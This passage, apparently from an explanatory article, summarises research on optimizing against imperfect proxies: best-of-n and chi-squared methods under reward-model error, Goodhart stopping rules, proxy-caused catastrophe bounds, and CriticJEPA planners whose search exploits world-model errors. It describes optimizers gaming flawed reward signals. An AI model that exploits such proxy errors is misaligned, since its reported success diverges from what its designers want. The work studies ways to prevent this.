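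*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a correct family. It examines how well a system can choose among answers drawn from π₀ when its reward model has a mean squared error of ε². No method can guarantee a regret below about √(Cε²)/4 against every rival with coverage C.

Best-of-n sampling does not reach this standard. Apart from constants and a logarithm, its regret is at most

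$$\frac{R\,C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\epsilon^2},$$

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term reflects the risk that no good answer is among the n, and it falls as n grows. The second grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely, so C for the resulting policy can be as high as n. Even with the best choice of n, the regret can be proportional to ε to the power 2/3. If the reward model's error fell a thousandfold, the regret would fall only a hundredfold.

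The proposed alternative also draws n answers and scores them, but it uses the scores to compute a threshold instead of picking the top answer. It then goes through fresh draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The accepted answer follows almost the same distribution as the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Drawing more answers brings the two distributions closer, so extra computation can't push the regret above the guarantee. With a well-chosen β, the regret matches the best possible rate. In tests on grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method kept its gains.

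The guarantee covers misspecification because ε² includes errors of every kind, but the right β depends on both ε and C. A developer could estimate ε by asking trusted judges to score a sample of answers. However, rare errors can account for most of ε, and the sample may miss them. In the example, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the one-in-a-million answer, which would make the estimate of ε zero instead of 10.

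### Stopping before the goal turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so a reward function defines a direction in which value rises fastest. The directions for the true reward and the proxy differ by an angle θ.

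The possible frequencies form a shape with flat faces. An optimizer that always climbs as steeply as possible starts in the proxy's direction and must turn whenever it reaches a face. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is certain to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. Equivalently, the proxy's gain per unit of movement must exceed sin θ times its maximum. The optimizer stops at the first step that fails this test. If θ may be as large as 30 degrees, it stops when the gain per unit has fallen to half its maximum.

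In simulations on random mazes, trees and other small environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases as optimization of the proxy became stronger. In the remaining cases, the strongest optimization did at least as well as any weaker one, so stopping early could not have helped.

The rule needs an upper limit on θ. In the LessWrong discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one commenter objected that such a limit assumes away the worst cases, where the proxy stops resembling the goal in some region. The monopolist's line is such a case. Over whole-number prices from 4 to 10, the angle between predicted and true revenue is about 115 degrees. A limit large enough to include that angle would forbid even the first step, although the line ranks every price up to 8 correctly. On the navigation task Wall, stopping after 11 iterations worked best, but Tian and colleagues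 learned this only by executing the plans.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a useful stopping point can exist even for a very poor proxy. They consider an optimizer that knows its environment perfectly but whose proxy contains a limited number of bits about its designer's preferences. They assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, and that any given outcome is unlikely to be attainable. Under these assumptions, unless the proxy contains a great many bits, an unlimited optimizer does worse than a safety threshold, which can be as high as the value of acting with no information.

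However few bits the designer can supply, though, some proxy optimized at the right strength does better than acting with no information. In this second theorem, a KL penalty limits the optimization by keeping the policy near the best uninformed ones. A proxy that is disastrous when optimized without limit can therefore be useful with the penalty. But the theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists. It doesn't show how to find the right strength for a given proxy, and the gain may be tiny.

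The number of bits needed for safety depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that even the most attainable outcome can be reached only one time in a million, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary proxy would achieve about 0.01. The bound is then 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small image file. Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive amounts because they argue that specifying a single safe outcome for a system such as a coding agent might take terabytes.

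### What caution gives up

A pessimist who distrusts every price above 6 earns 420 instead of the 480 available at a price of 8, and never discovers the loss because the records include no sales at 8. The loss grows with the share of poorly observed options. If 900 of the 1,000 actions were poorly observed, the pessimist would choose among the other 100 and get 2.5 on average, while someone who could try the uncertain actions first would get 3.2.

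In an example by Huang and colleagues, a common action has value ½, one of two rare actions has value 1, and the other has value 0. The data often contain neither rare action, so any choice between them is a guess. A chi-squared penalty keeps the policy mostly on the common action, while a weak KL penalty can let a wrong guess move the policy mostly to the action with value 0.

Pessimism also differs from maximizing expected value. Suppose a familiar action is worth 3, while an untested one is worth 5 on average with a standard deviation of 10. A pessimist takes the familiar action and gives up 2 on average. Smith and Winkler's shrinkage would select the untested action, which is the better choice if the estimates are well calibrated and a bad result does no lasting harm. Pessimism makes more sense when a mistake is irreversible or when nobody can say how large the model's errors might be.

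### Letting the model judge proposals

A planner can also lose less value by searching only among plans that are both promising and familiar. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this without changing the world models. The original planner used up to 90 steps of gradient descent to improve its plans. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, the first 10 steps reduced the real distance to the target from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the real distance was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling.

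They then executed eight plans from each of three sources in each of 300 situations. A random choice would pick the best of eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and real ranking | Model picks the best plan | Real error of the chosen plan | Average underestimate of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
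| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model could rank plans from elsewhere but not those produced by its own search. The search plans may have been harder to rank because they were similar in quality, but that would not explain why the model underestimated their errors by so much. Recorded actions were easy to rank but often unsuited to the current goal.

CriticJEPA trains a network on recorded runs to propose actions that lead from one state to another, then generates many proposals and uses the world model to choose one. On AntMaze, this raised success from 67.6% to 78.7% with about an eightieth of the computation. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the proposal, raised success to 89.1%. A short search again did better than a long one in a separate test on one world model, where success was 94.7% with two steps and 90.7% with twenty.

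When the decision maker chooses one of 100 plans proposed by the network, any given plan is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single proposal. The decision maker therefore knows how strong the selection is without estimating the model's errors. But this limit is relative to the network's proposals, and the network may propose plans unlike anything in the records.

How much the world model contributes also varies by task. On the robot-arm task Cube, a single proposal with no check by the model succeeded every time, compared with about 49% for gradient search, so imitating the records was enough. On PushT, with a two-level world model, a single proposal succeeded 35% of the time. Selection by the model raised this to 52%, and short refinement raised it to 57%. With a three-level model, the best version succeeded only 23% of the time; the short recorded episodes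 provided few usable examples for training that model.
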